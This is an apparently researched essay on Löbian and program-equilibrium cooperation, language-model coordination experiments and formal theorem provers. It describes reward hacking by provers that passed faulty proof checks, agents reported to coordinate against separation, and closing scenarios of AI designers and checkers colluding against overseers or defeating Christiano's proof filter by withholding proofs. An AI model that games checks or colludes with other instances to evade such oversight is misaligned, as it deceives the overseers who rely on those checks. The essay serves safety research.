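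Duclaux and colleagues proved a general theorem about that last case. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, whatever program it has submitted and whatever information that program receives, the player could substitute another program that looks the same to the opponent and makes any given move. If both players have undetectable deviations and each submits a single program, without mixing, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

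The proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma is short:

1. Suppose that programs P and Q are an equilibrium in which P cooperates.
2. P's owner can replace P with a program that looks the same to Q but defects.
3. Q receives the same information as before, so it makes the same move as before.
4. P's owner now gets 3 instead of 2 if Q cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if Q defects.
5. P's owner therefore gains by switching, so P and Q were not an equilibrium after all.

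The same argument applies to Q, so in any equilibrium both programs defect. Two DefectBots are an equilibrium, whatever the players can see.

Information about an opponent helps a player only if it depends on what the opponent will actually do. Even detailed information is no help if a defecting program could look exactly the same. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a player that knows its opponent only from the opponent's answers to a set of test questions. The opponent can change its behaviour outside the tests without being noticed, so the tests deter it from defecting only if it can't tell them from the real game.

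However, the theorem doesn't explain the thresholds in the table. Whenever the transparency level is above 0, each of the eight programs produces a different list of probabilities, with the highest probability on itself. A program that knew how the signals were made could therefore identify its opponent exactly from the list, even at a level of 0.01. The eight programs instead only add up probabilities and compare the total with α, so the thresholds depend on that rule as much as on the information.

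The theorem also assumes that players would switch programs for a better payoff, so it doesn't rule out cooperation between identical instances that simply make the same move.

### Neural networks have to learn to cooperate

Duclaux and colleagues expect advanced language models to cooperate more when they know more about each other, but say that much work remains to connect their "toy programs" to large neural networks. Their simulations can't settle whether language models will behave this way, because each of the eight programs follows a short rule written by a person. Mathematicians can therefore prove what the programs do, which is seldom possible for a large network. The thresholds also can't be applied to networks, because a transparency of 0.48 is a fraction of the uncertainty among these eight programs, and there is no agreed list of alternatives for each network.

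The programs also had their rules from the start, whereas a network would have to learn one. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks learn such a rule. The players see only one number, a noisy measure of how different their two policies are.

A simple case shows why that can be enough. Suppose each player cooperates if the number is at most some threshold, and the number is the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. In the version with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, a player who defects alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate and get 3 each. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time, but the difference in thresholds also makes its opponent defect 10% of the time, so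 the player's average payoff falls to 2.9.

Oesterheld and colleagues gave the networks a game with complicated moves. Each network had to produce a mathematical function, which counted as cooperation to the extent that it was close to one target and as defection to the extent that it was close to another. Each network scored −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The two networks took turns training, each to maximize its score against the other's current version.

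Networks that started from random weights generally ended in mutual defection. In all 26 runs, at least one network scored below −5, and the average score was −5.26. Cooperation is hard to start because cooperating only with similar opponents works well if the opponent already does the same, but the best response to an opponent that ignores similarity is to defect. A network is also unlikely to find the complicated cooperative function by chance.

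Oesterheld and colleagues then trained each network beforehand to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated networks. This taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect when it was large. With this pretraining, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully at first, but quickly lost part of that cooperation once they began training against each other. A different training method, in which each network takes into account that its opponent is also learning, sometimes led to cooperation too, but less reliably than pretraining.

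## Experiments with language models

Language models can read a description of another player and reason about it in words, which the networks in the similarity experiments could not do. This makes them an obvious place to look for Löbian cooperation outside proof-searching programs. But their reasoning is not formal proof, so it isn't clear that the bounded Löb theorem applies to them.

### What an informal reasoner would need

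Critch and colleagues list three features that a reasoner needs for the bounded theorem to apply:

- a language that can express numbers and computable functions, and can introduce abbreviations and expand them again
- a process for deriving beliefs from other beliefs, such as writing a proof
- a way to treat a derivation as an object and refer to what it costs, for example in time or memory

They argue that a reasoner lacking one of these features would become more powerful by gaining it, so highly general reasoners may well have all three. They leave exact definitions of "belief" and "derivation" to later work.

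A language model can write about numbers, functions and the lengths of arguments, so it arguably has all three features in some form. It may still lack the reliability that the theorem assumes, because it may reach a conclusion in one run and miss it in the next, whereas a valid proof is valid for everyone who checks it. It also lacks FairBot's built-in rule for acting on a proof, unless its instructions or training supply one.

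Critch similarly cautions that Löb's theorem is not a theorem about people, because even when its assumptions roughly hold for a group of them, its conclusion holds only sometimes. Critch still thinks that people sometimes cooperate because they expect each other to, and that their reasoning occasionally resembles the steps of the proof.

Critch and colleagues also sketch what a Löbian argument might look like in ordinary language. Two institutions inspect each other and find that each has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. They then sign a document stating that the document and the inspection records are a self-evident prediction that both will cooperate. Members of both institutions read it, conclude that the other side will cooperate, and so cooperate. The document is openly circular and enforces nothing, and it works only because of the two policies and the evidence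 for them.

Language models could also end up making the same choice for simpler reasons. If two copies of a model are each asked to name a city and both name Paris, their shared training may have made Paris the most likely answer. Or each may have looked for an option that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. A third explanation is that each copy worked out what the other would do from how the other decides, and only this one resembles the theorems.

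### Models that write programs for each other to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand strategic programs. They asked twelve models whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the comments and class names were removed, and 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced nearly all the names in the code. Models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning first. Mistral Small, a small model, improved from 40% to 80% on the programs with their class names intact.

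FairBot also needs this skill, but the test covers only the easy part of it. The opponent in each question always cooperates without reading any code, so the model doesn't have to predict a program that is predicting it.

In the main experiment, copies of Kimi-K2, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote programs to play each other. Each run had ten stages. In every stage, each copy wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. While running, a program could read its opponent's current code. When writing a program, the model could see the opponent's code from the previous stage and the results so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

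Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some models only to maximise their score, told others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and allowed a third group to deceive opponents when it helped. All three types generally scored best against the cooperative models. The score-maximising and deceptive models exploited the cooperative ones moderately, but the deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into replicator dynamics. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In the Coin Game, the models told only to maximise their score took over.

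The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, ending up as variants of tit for tat. Repeated play is enough to explain this cooperation, since a program that copies its opponent's last move doesn't have to prove anything.

Some models did reason closely about the other player. In one Coin Game run, a model given the deceptive instructions noticed that its opponent chose coins by a fixed rule and did not react to the code it read. The model wrote a program that worked out the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves and then picked the best move. It also planned to disguise this calculation as a simpler rule. But the approach worked because the opponent was not making the same calculation in return.

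Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment did not involve proof-based cooperation, since it used no formal verification and the models could not import a theorem prover into their programs. It therefore can't show whether a model would write a FairBot if it had the tools.

A smaller experiment was closer to CliqueBot. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3, another open-weight model, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, not only identical ones. Two copies of the model wrote their programs separately, and the programs then played each other for 20 rounds. Over ten matches, the programs cooperated in 342 of 400 moves (85.5%).

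Similarity may not have been the main reason. After a round in which both had cooperated, the programs cooperated again 305 times out of 306. They cooperated in only 37 of the other 94 moves. The instructions had also suggested starting cooperatively and using tit for tat when the analysis of the code was inconclusive. Shared instructions and reciprocity could produce these numbers even if the programs learned little from each other's code.

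### Strategies in plain English

In Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each strategy is a short document in English rather than code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units of value and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. The game is played only once, so a strategy can't rely on its opponent's past moves.

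Glass entered nine strategies, and each acted as dictator once towards every strategy, including itself. Of the 36 pairs of different strategies, both shared in 19, both took everything in 8, and one shared while the other took in 9. A strategy called Mirror, which shares exactly when the recipient would share with it, scored highest, and the strategy that always takes came last. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78.

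Mirror looks like FairBot in plain English, but their rules differ logically. If A means "the first Mirror shares" and B means "the second Mirror shares", their rules require only A ↔ B, which holds whether both share or both take. FairBot's rule is A ↔ □B, and the box leaves only one possible outcome. Mirror's rule has no box, so Löb's theorem doesn't determine what two Mirrors do.

The judge decided that Mirrors share with each other. Glass prints the judge's reasoning from a match in which it had to predict how a population of Mirrors would behave. The judge compared Mirror to tit for tat, called it cooperative in nature, and saw no reason for identical players to defect against each other. Glass acknowledges that logic does not force this answer, and suggests that it is right because the strategy's author probably intended it.

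That appeals to a salient option. Mirror's rule is logically equivalent to "take if and only if the recipient would take from me", which sounds much less friendly, and a judge could reasonably give that version the opposite answer. For programs that search for proofs, the corresponding change turns FairBot into CupodBot, and the theorem determines both outcomes. In this game, the tone of the document may determine the outcome instead. The same model also interprets both players' strategies, so the game doesn't test whether two separate reasoners would settle on the same answer.

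Even strategies meant to reward cooperation sometimes took from each other. For example, Cooperation coalition does not share with strategies that it classifies as too generous. Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat a strategy that always shares. Cooperation coalition would take from such a strategy, so Chivalry takes from Cooperation coalition, which takes from Chivalry in return.

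### Copies that have to match or differ

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how well copies of a model coordinate without exchanging messages. They gave 16 models twelve open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a positive number, and collected 50 separate answers to each under three instructions. Under the first, the model only had to give a valid answer. Under the other two, it would be rewarded only for matching another language model's answer, or only for differing from it. They also tested 301 people, each under one of the instructions.

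The table gives the probability that two answers agree.

| Players | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Average over all pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies agreed 58% of the time when nobody had asked them to and 72% of the time when they had an incentive to match, so shared training explains much of their success at matching. The 14-point difference probably understates the incentive's effect, because the instructions for matching also told the models to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that advice to the version without an incentive, agreement fell to 45% among the 14 models that were still available.

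Much of the improvement came from models choosing salient options. They answered 1 about 6% of the time when asked to name any positive number, but 79% of the time when they had to match. The letter E, the most common letter in English, ranked fifth among their answers when they didn't have to match and made up half of them when they did.

The models also reasoned about the other player. Ballestero and colleagues had another language model classify the written reasoning. When the models were rewarded for matching, the share of reasoning that discussed what the other player would find obvious, or which answer was uniquely suitable, rose by 68 percentage points, but agreement rose by only 14. A model's stated reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how much that reasoning changed its choice.

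This is closer to the theorems than shared training is, but it is still a search for a focal point. Each player chooses the answer that stands out, without first establishing what the other will do. The Löbian argument works even if no option stands out.

Telling the models that they faced an identical copy made little difference. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and fell by 2.0 when differing was rewarded. The models had taken in the information, since they mentioned the copy much more often in their reasoning. The main data date from November 2025, and newer models may make better use of the information.

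Copies of the same model were worst at avoiding each other. They still agreed 27% of the time when they needed to differ, and copies of one model, Gemma3-27B, agreed 93% of the time. The models were able to give other answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had 14 of them list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, two copies agreed only 12% of the time. So copies can settle on the same output even when instructed to avoid it, which is a form of unintended coordination that doesn't require either copy to reason about the other.

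In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that more reasoning did not help models match each other's choices, which suggests that reasoning about the other player is not the main cause of matching. They gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. When the task was just to pick an option, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When the task was to coordinate, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

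Aharon and colleagues then varied how much two of OpenAI's open-weight models reasoned before answering. More reasoning did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate argument and then made an arbitrary choice, such as the first option in the list. Because the order varied, this was a bad way to match a player who might see a different option first.

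Coordination did improve when the models came from the same family, as one would expect if shared training matters. On the Nottingham questions, it also rose above the human level when the prompt asked models to choose the option most culturally relevant to people. The models could evidently coordinate once the prompt specified which kind of salience to use, but reasoning for longer did not lead them to it.

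### Models told that they face themselves

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) studied what happens when a model only thinks it is playing itself. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60%, and the players split it equally. Each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the other player gains 0.8. If both contribute everything, each gets 16 points per round, compared with 10 if neither contributes.

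GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In some games the instructions described the opponent as another AI agent. In others they falsely named the model itself as its opponent. Some instructions also told the model to put collective welfare first, and others to maximise its own payoff. Long and Teplica ran 100 games for each combination, then repeated the experiment with reworded instructions.

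The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed, on average, when the instructions gave its own name. Both players had the same kind of goal.

| Model | Collective goal | Selfish goal | Collective goal, reworded | Selfish goal, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
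| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

According to one sentence in the paper, contributions also fell when both players had the selfish goal, but the paper's table of differences shows the rise reported here.

Shared training can't explain these changes, because the opponent was in fact a different model and only its description varied. The models were responding to a belief about the other player, which makes this the study closest to the third explanation. But their responses only partly match sound reasoning about a copy. A player who expects its copy to choose as it does should contribute everything, whether it cares about the group or only about itself. That fits the increase under the selfish goal but not the decrease under the collective one.

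With the reworded instructions, the effect also became much smaller, and in several cases it reversed. But Long and Teplica had also stopped asking the models to explain their reasoning before each move and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round. Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes treated those repetitions as a hint. In one game it counted seven reminders and remarked on their "increasing emphasis on the competitive framing". The reminders, as well as the idea of facing a copy, may therefore have contributed to the larger effect in the first version.

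## What present mathematical provers have and lack

Unlike the language models in these experiments, provers output formal proofs, so they are a natural place to look for something like FairBot. But to cooperate, two FairBots need more than valid proofs. They must be able to state facts about programs, have each other's code, find proofs that are short enough, follow a rule that turns a proof into an action, and have at least two actions to choose from.

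### How provers learn and run together

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built to find proofs in Lean. People usually write Lean proofs as a series of tactics, short commands that each carry out one step. After each tactic, Lean displays the goals that still need a proof. AlphaProof's neural network takes this display as input, suggests the next tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. A search program runs the suggestions in Lean, discards those that fail, and explores the most promising of the rest.

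The network first learned to imitate public code and mathematical text, and then about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's main library. Its main training was reinforcement learning, in which it attempted millions of problems and learned from the attempts that succeeded. Every tactic carried a reward of −1, so shorter proofs scored higher. If a proof split into separate goals, only the longest branch counted toward the score.

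Few problems were available in Lean, so a specialised version of Gemini, Google's general language model, translated about a million informal problems into some 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations were still usable exercises because AlphaProof could disprove a statement as well as prove it.

Many copies of AlphaProof worked at the same time. A central program, the matchmaker, assigned each copy a statement and specified whether to prove or disprove it. Each copy sent the proofs it found to a single learner, which updated the network for all of them. One copy's success therefore changed how the others searched, although the design included no messages between copies.

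In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a much smaller prover of similar design from scratch. Its reinforcement learning took 45 hours and used about 97,000 formal statements.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes how Meituan, a Chinese technology company, trained a general language model to translate problems into Lean, outline proofs, and write them in full. The model can read Lean's error messages and try again. It can also split a theorem into lemmas, prove each one in separate attempts, and use the results in the main proof.

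| | AlphaProof | NanoProof | LongCat-Flash-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 billion | 1 billion | 560 billion |
| Starting point | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text | 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code | A general language model |
| Reward | −1 for each step in the longest branch | −1 for each step in the longest branch | For a proof that passes the checks |
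| Output | Proofs and disproofs | Proofs | Formal statements, outlines and proofs |
| Best score on MiniF2F | 99.6% | 50.8% | 97.1% |

A token is a word or a piece of one. MiniF2F is a standard set of competition and undergraduate problems. The three scores come from very different computing budgets, so they are only roughly comparable.

Some of the strongest systems use a general-purpose model instead of their own mathematical one. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), Numina-Lean-Agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with added tools for Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Agents of this kind may share their work openly. In Kripner and Straka's *OpenProver* (2026), a planner keeps a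 whiteboard and a store of findings, and assigns parts of the problem to parallel workers.

NanoProof comes closest to being a mathematics-only prover. AlphaProof's network is almost as narrow, but the whole system is not, because its problems came from Gemini. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini also generated candidate answers for AlphaProof to try to prove or refute. LongCat-Flash-Prover and Numina-Lean-Agent are general models applied to mathematics. Meituan included conversation and general-knowledge data in LongCat-Flash-Prover's training, and the prover answers graduate-level science questions almost as well as the company's general model (79.2% against 80.5%).

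Even NanoProof probably doesn't meet the requirements of Hubinger's STEM AI proposal, because text about mathematics and code is full of word problems and comments written for human readers. AlphaProof shows that a network with fairly narrow training can perform very well. But Kripner and Straka point out that developers can use a frontier language model for proving without adapting it, whereas a prover like theirs needs specially prepared data and search software before it can run. Developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer general models.

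### Facts about programs

Provers clearly meet the requirement of being able to state facts about programs. Duclaux and colleagues' AI agents proved theorems about FairBot. *Keel* (2026) presents a proof checker designed to run inside the Linux kernel. Its developers used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help prove in Lean that the checker is logically sound and that its running time grows in proportion to the size of its input. FairBot also contains a proof checker, so general models already work on programs much like parts of FairBot.

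AlphaProof and NanoProof accept any statement written in Lean, including one about a program. Their training consisted largely of competition mathematics, and they don't choose their own problems, so someone would have to pose the question about the other instance.

### Access to the other instance

FairBot receives its opponent's complete program, but AlphaProof receives a list of hypotheses and goals that doesn't include the other copies' weights. NanoProof's developers trained it on sequences of 768 tokens. Even if each token could encode one parameter, a sequence would hold less than a millionth of the model's parameters.

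A general agent could get around this by opening the weights file with other software. The weights of NanoProof and LongCat-Flash-Prover are public, so anyone can put them on a machine an agent can access.

However, an instance's output depends on its input, the random numbers that select each token, and the software that runs it, as well as on its weights. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* notes that the programs Meituan used for training and for generating text are not guaranteed to produce bit-for-bit identical results from the same network. A proof about the network's mathematical description may therefore not hold for the running instance.

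*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a safety proof for any program is about a mathematical model of how the program executes. Such models can contain mistakes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and another in the formal model of the processor.

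### How long a proof about a network would be

Suppose an instance did have everything it needed to predict another. Let the other be a network with 7 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens. For each token, the network multiplies every parameter by some number and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter:

2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10⁴ = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations

A proof that simply traces the computation needs at least one step for each operation, so it has about 10¹⁴ steps.

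The xv6 proof is among the largest machine-checked proofs of 2026, at about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. If each step of the trace took one line, the trace would be nearly 90 million times as long and, at 50 characters a line, would fill 7,000 terabytes. This comparison is crude, because one line of Rocq can cover many elementary steps, while a single multiplication of rounded numbers may need several lines. But the trace would still be far out of reach if the estimate were off by a factor of a thousand, or if we compared it with a proof a hundred times as long as xv6's.

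Just writing down the network's weights would take 28 billion characters at four characters per parameter, about 350 times the length of the xv6 proof if its lines average 50 characters.

Two networks also cannot trace each other, whatever their budgets. Each token a network writes adds 14 billion steps to a proof that traces it, so each network would have to write billions of times as much as the other, which is impossible.

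Lean's `native_decide` command keeps the written proof very short by compiling a program, running it, and accepting the result as proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) warn against it in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* because the proof then depends on the whole compiler, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. A more basic problem arises when two instances use the command to predict each other, because they then simulate each other and never finish.

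### What a shorter proof would have to exploit

The xv6 proof covers every run of the operating system, however long, because it deals with the 8,725 machine instructions in the code rather than each execution of them. The proof that two FairBots cooperate is short for a similar reason. It relies on a few lines of FairBot's code and doesn't trace the search.

A network's weights contain no such lines, so a proof much shorter than the trace would have to rely on an equivalent. There are three obvious places to look for one.

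AlphaProof's developers ran every finished proof through Lean's standard checker and confirmed that it used only Lean's three usual axioms. One can give a short proof, based on the code that runs this check, that anything the system reports as a theorem has passed it, whatever the network's weights are. That proof doesn't establish whether the network will find a proof of a particular statement. The surrounding code would need to guarantee more to establish that, for example by searching through every short proof, as FairBot(k) does.

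The weights might contain a simple pattern that makes the network behave, on the inputs that matter, like a program of a few lines. A prover could then reason about that program instead, but it would still have to prove that the program matches the network, and that proof would have to deal with the weights. Training rewards correct outputs and does not require such a pattern.

If two instances have the same weights, input and random numbers, there is a very short proof that the other outputs whatever the first outputs, however large the network is. That proof is enough for CIMCIC to cooperate with an exact copy, but it isn't available when one instance writes a mathematical proof and the other reviews it, because their inputs differ.

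### Proving a theorem about FairBot and behaving like FairBot

Suppose someone asks AlphaProof to prove that two FairBots with large budgets cooperate. If it succeeds, it outputs a proof, just as it would if asked to prove that two CupodBots defect. In both cases, the reward depends on the number of steps, and the conclusion doesn't affect what the prover does next.

A general agent could follow FairBot's rule if its instructions contained it. For example, an overseer might carelessly write, "Don't report a disagreement if you can show that the other reviewer won't report it either." The training methods described above include no such rule. AlphaProof and NanoProof don't take instructions in words, so their developers would have to build the rule into the reward or the surrounding program.

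A prover's ordinary rule, which is to output a proof if it finds one, is enough in one contrived case. Suppose prover 1 has to prove that prover 2 will solve its problem, and prover 2 has to prove that prover 1 will solve its problem. Let A be "prover 1 outputs a proof" and B be "prover 2 outputs a proof". The rule then gives □B → A and □A → B, the same circular conditions as between two FairBots. If both provers search all proofs up to a large enough budget, and the proof system can verify that they do, the bounded Löb theorem implies that both succeed.

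Real provers don't search through all proofs. NanoProof samples six tactics at a time, each at most 24 tokens long, and may never try the one it needs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Somebody would also have to assign this odd pair of problems, and they would get the two correct proofs they asked for.

### What the output leaves open

FairBot can cooperate or defect. A prover has less freedom, because a sound system has no proofs of false statements. If a statement is true, the prover can find a proof or fail to find one, and it may have many proofs to choose from.

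Developers already remove some of that choice for other reasons. Kripner and Straka have a program delete every tactic that a finished proof doesn't need. In their example, NanoProof used 30 tactics to show that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), when three were enough. In one typical training run, the program shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. Shortening proofs leaves less room for an arbitrary pattern in the output, though two different short proofs of the same theorem may both remain possible.

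Failing to find a proof matters more if overseers use one prover instance to look for another's errors, for example by asking it to disprove a formal statement that the other produced. Finding no disproof then has the same effect as withholding one, so the checking prover has something like FairBot's two actions. But AlphaProof's training does not encourage withholding disproofs, because the learner discards failed attempts and trains the network only on proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted.

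Translating mathematics into Lean gives a model far more freedom, because Lean can't check whether the translation keeps the original meaning. Before the 2024 Olympiad, DeepMind's system correctly translated 60% of a set of 50 Olympiad problems on the first attempt. Meituan has a second language model discard translations that seem to change a problem's meaning, so it matters whether the two models are independent.

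Language models are also rather poor at this check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two of them 92 problems from Lean benchmarks, paired with formal statements, and asked whether each pair contained any of six kinds of error. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Newer models may do better.

### Proofs that pass the check without proving the theorem

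A proof checker is meant to remove the need to trust the prover, but reinforcement learning rewards the prover for any proof the checker accepts, including invalid ones.

NanoProof produced 12 such proofs. It interacted with Lean through a program that originally did not pass each new piece of a proof to Lean's kernel. One of the 12 was a supposed proof that x = 47/24 in an algebra problem. The answer is right, but the proof has a gap, and Lean rejects it when checking the whole file. Kripner and Straka repaired the program and now check all of NanoProof's proofs separately in Lean.

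DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open-weight Chinese prover, benefited from a bug in Lean. In versions before 4.20.0, a tactic called `apply?` could report success although the kernel had not accepted the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three of the prover's published solutions that relied on this bug. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), the prover's developers had reported the exploit themselves.

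The clearest measurements come from *LongCat-Flash-Prover*. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of proofs that passed jumped. The check confirmed that the file compiled and that the final theorem was unchanged, but it allowed the model to edit everything around the theorem, so the model could add definitions and commands that made the proof pass without establishing the intended result. Meituan wrote a stricter check and restarted training from step 80. The table shows how many of 1,024 proofs passed under each version.

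| Check | Model trained with the loophole | Model retrained with the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| The final theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The strict check also passes | 286 | 499 |

About 70% of the first model's attempts compiled but failed the strict check. Retraining helped a great deal, but 216 of the second model's 715 compiling proofs still failed the check.

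A prover can also exploit a mistake in the formal statement of a problem. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Its proof was trivial but valid, and it usefully exposed the mistake, which nobody had noticed.

AI systems have found flaws in Lean's kernel as well. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three flaws that OpenAI had found by having AI attack the kernel. An OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two separate proofs of a contradiction. This was deliberate testing, so it isn't evidence of unintended behaviour. But a FairBot that searched for proofs in the flawed version of Lean could "prove" that DefectBot cooperates, and would then cooperate while DefectBot defected.

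The NanoProof case is the most relevant to mathematics-only provers. The network had almost no material about people to learn from and needed no plan to deceive anyone, but it still produced outputs that its developers didn't want, because a faulty check rewarded them.

None of these cases involved one instance predicting another. Copies of LongCat-Flash-Prover produced the same kind of false proof hundreds of times, but their shared weights and faulty training are enough to explain this. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that in 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to work separately coordinated by exchanging messages. These were general agents, not mathematics-only provers.

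## Arguments about unintended coordination, and possible safeguards

According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), keeping instances from exchanging messages would not be enough to prevent coordination. His 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, which MIRI later reissued in edited form as *AGI Ruin*, includes an objection to plans that set different AIs against each other. He argues that these plans stop working once the AIs can reason about each other's code, or even about probabilities over what that code might be. He thinks any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent.

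In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs microscopic machines and another checks the designs for the overseers. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. It doesn't need to know what the checker wants, but the checker must be able to verify the commitment. People can't verify it, so they can't take part in such deals. In his simpler version, the designer hides the code of a new AI in its design. The checker sees that this new AI would divide the universe between the two of them, and approves the design.

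In the first version, the checker acts on something it has verified about the designer, much as FairBot does. In the second, the design carries a message. Neither version fits a mathematics-only prover well, because the designer and checker both have goals outside their task and the overseers will build what the designer proposes. A prover that outputs theorems has much less to offer a checker. But Hubinger expected that training could give even a STEM AI its own goals, so the example can't be dismissed just because nobody intends a prover to have goals.

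Yudkowsky's claim also goes further than the theorems. The bounded Löb theorem requires exact code and strict proofs, whereas he expects AIs to coordinate using probabilities. Payor's lemma for probabilities partly addresses this difference, but it applies only to agents that already follow a suitable rule.

Other writers share the underlying worry. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to the hope, expressed in a Foresight Institute book, that a variety of AIs would restrain each other like the branches of the US government. The post argues that the AIs might restrain each other and still act towards people like a single government that nobody can check. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger considers training agents together so that they learn to cooperate. He worries that they would cooperate with each other but not with people, just as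 people might not cooperate with aliens very unlike themselves.

### Asking an untrusted AI only for proofs

In two posts from 2010, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, looked for a way to use a hostile AI safely. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* is about building a box strong enough to hold it. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) is about getting something useful out of the box, such as a mathematical proof.

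A proof checker can establish that a proof is valid, but a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and a clever AI could choose one that contains a hidden message. Christiano therefore puts a filter between the AI and its overseers. The filter checks each proof and reports only whether it is valid and has the requested form. It always reports at a fixed time, so the AI can't send a signal by answering early or late. The overseers use a new instance of the AI for every question. Each instance wants to be released more than anything else, and the overseers release it if it succeeds and destroy it if it fails.

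The overseers can then reconstruct a proof one character at a time. Suppose, unrealistically, that the only valid proofs of a theorem are the strings 011, 101 and 110. The overseers ask one instance for a proof of length 1, another for length 2 and a third for length 3, and only the third succeeds. They ask the next instance for a proof that starts with 0, and it succeeds. A request for a proof that starts with 00 fails, as does a request for one that starts with 010, so the proof must be 011. This is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, and no instance chose it.

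A long proof would require many questions, but Christiano describes a method that needs only about 80 for a proof of a trillion characters. The overseers first find the proof's length with about 40 questions, each of which halves the range of possible lengths. They then add random conditions, each met by about half of all strings. If there are 1,024 valid proofs, for example, ten conditions leave about one. The overseers use another 40 questions to find the right number of conditions. The filter can then let the remaining proof through in full, since the AI has no other proof to choose.

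The scheme fails if the instances coordinate. Suppose they all have the goal of getting 110 to the overseers, because it contains a message. The instance asked for a proof that starts with 0 withholds 011, and the one asked for a proof that starts with 10 withholds 101. The overseers conclude that the proof starts with 11, and end up with 110.

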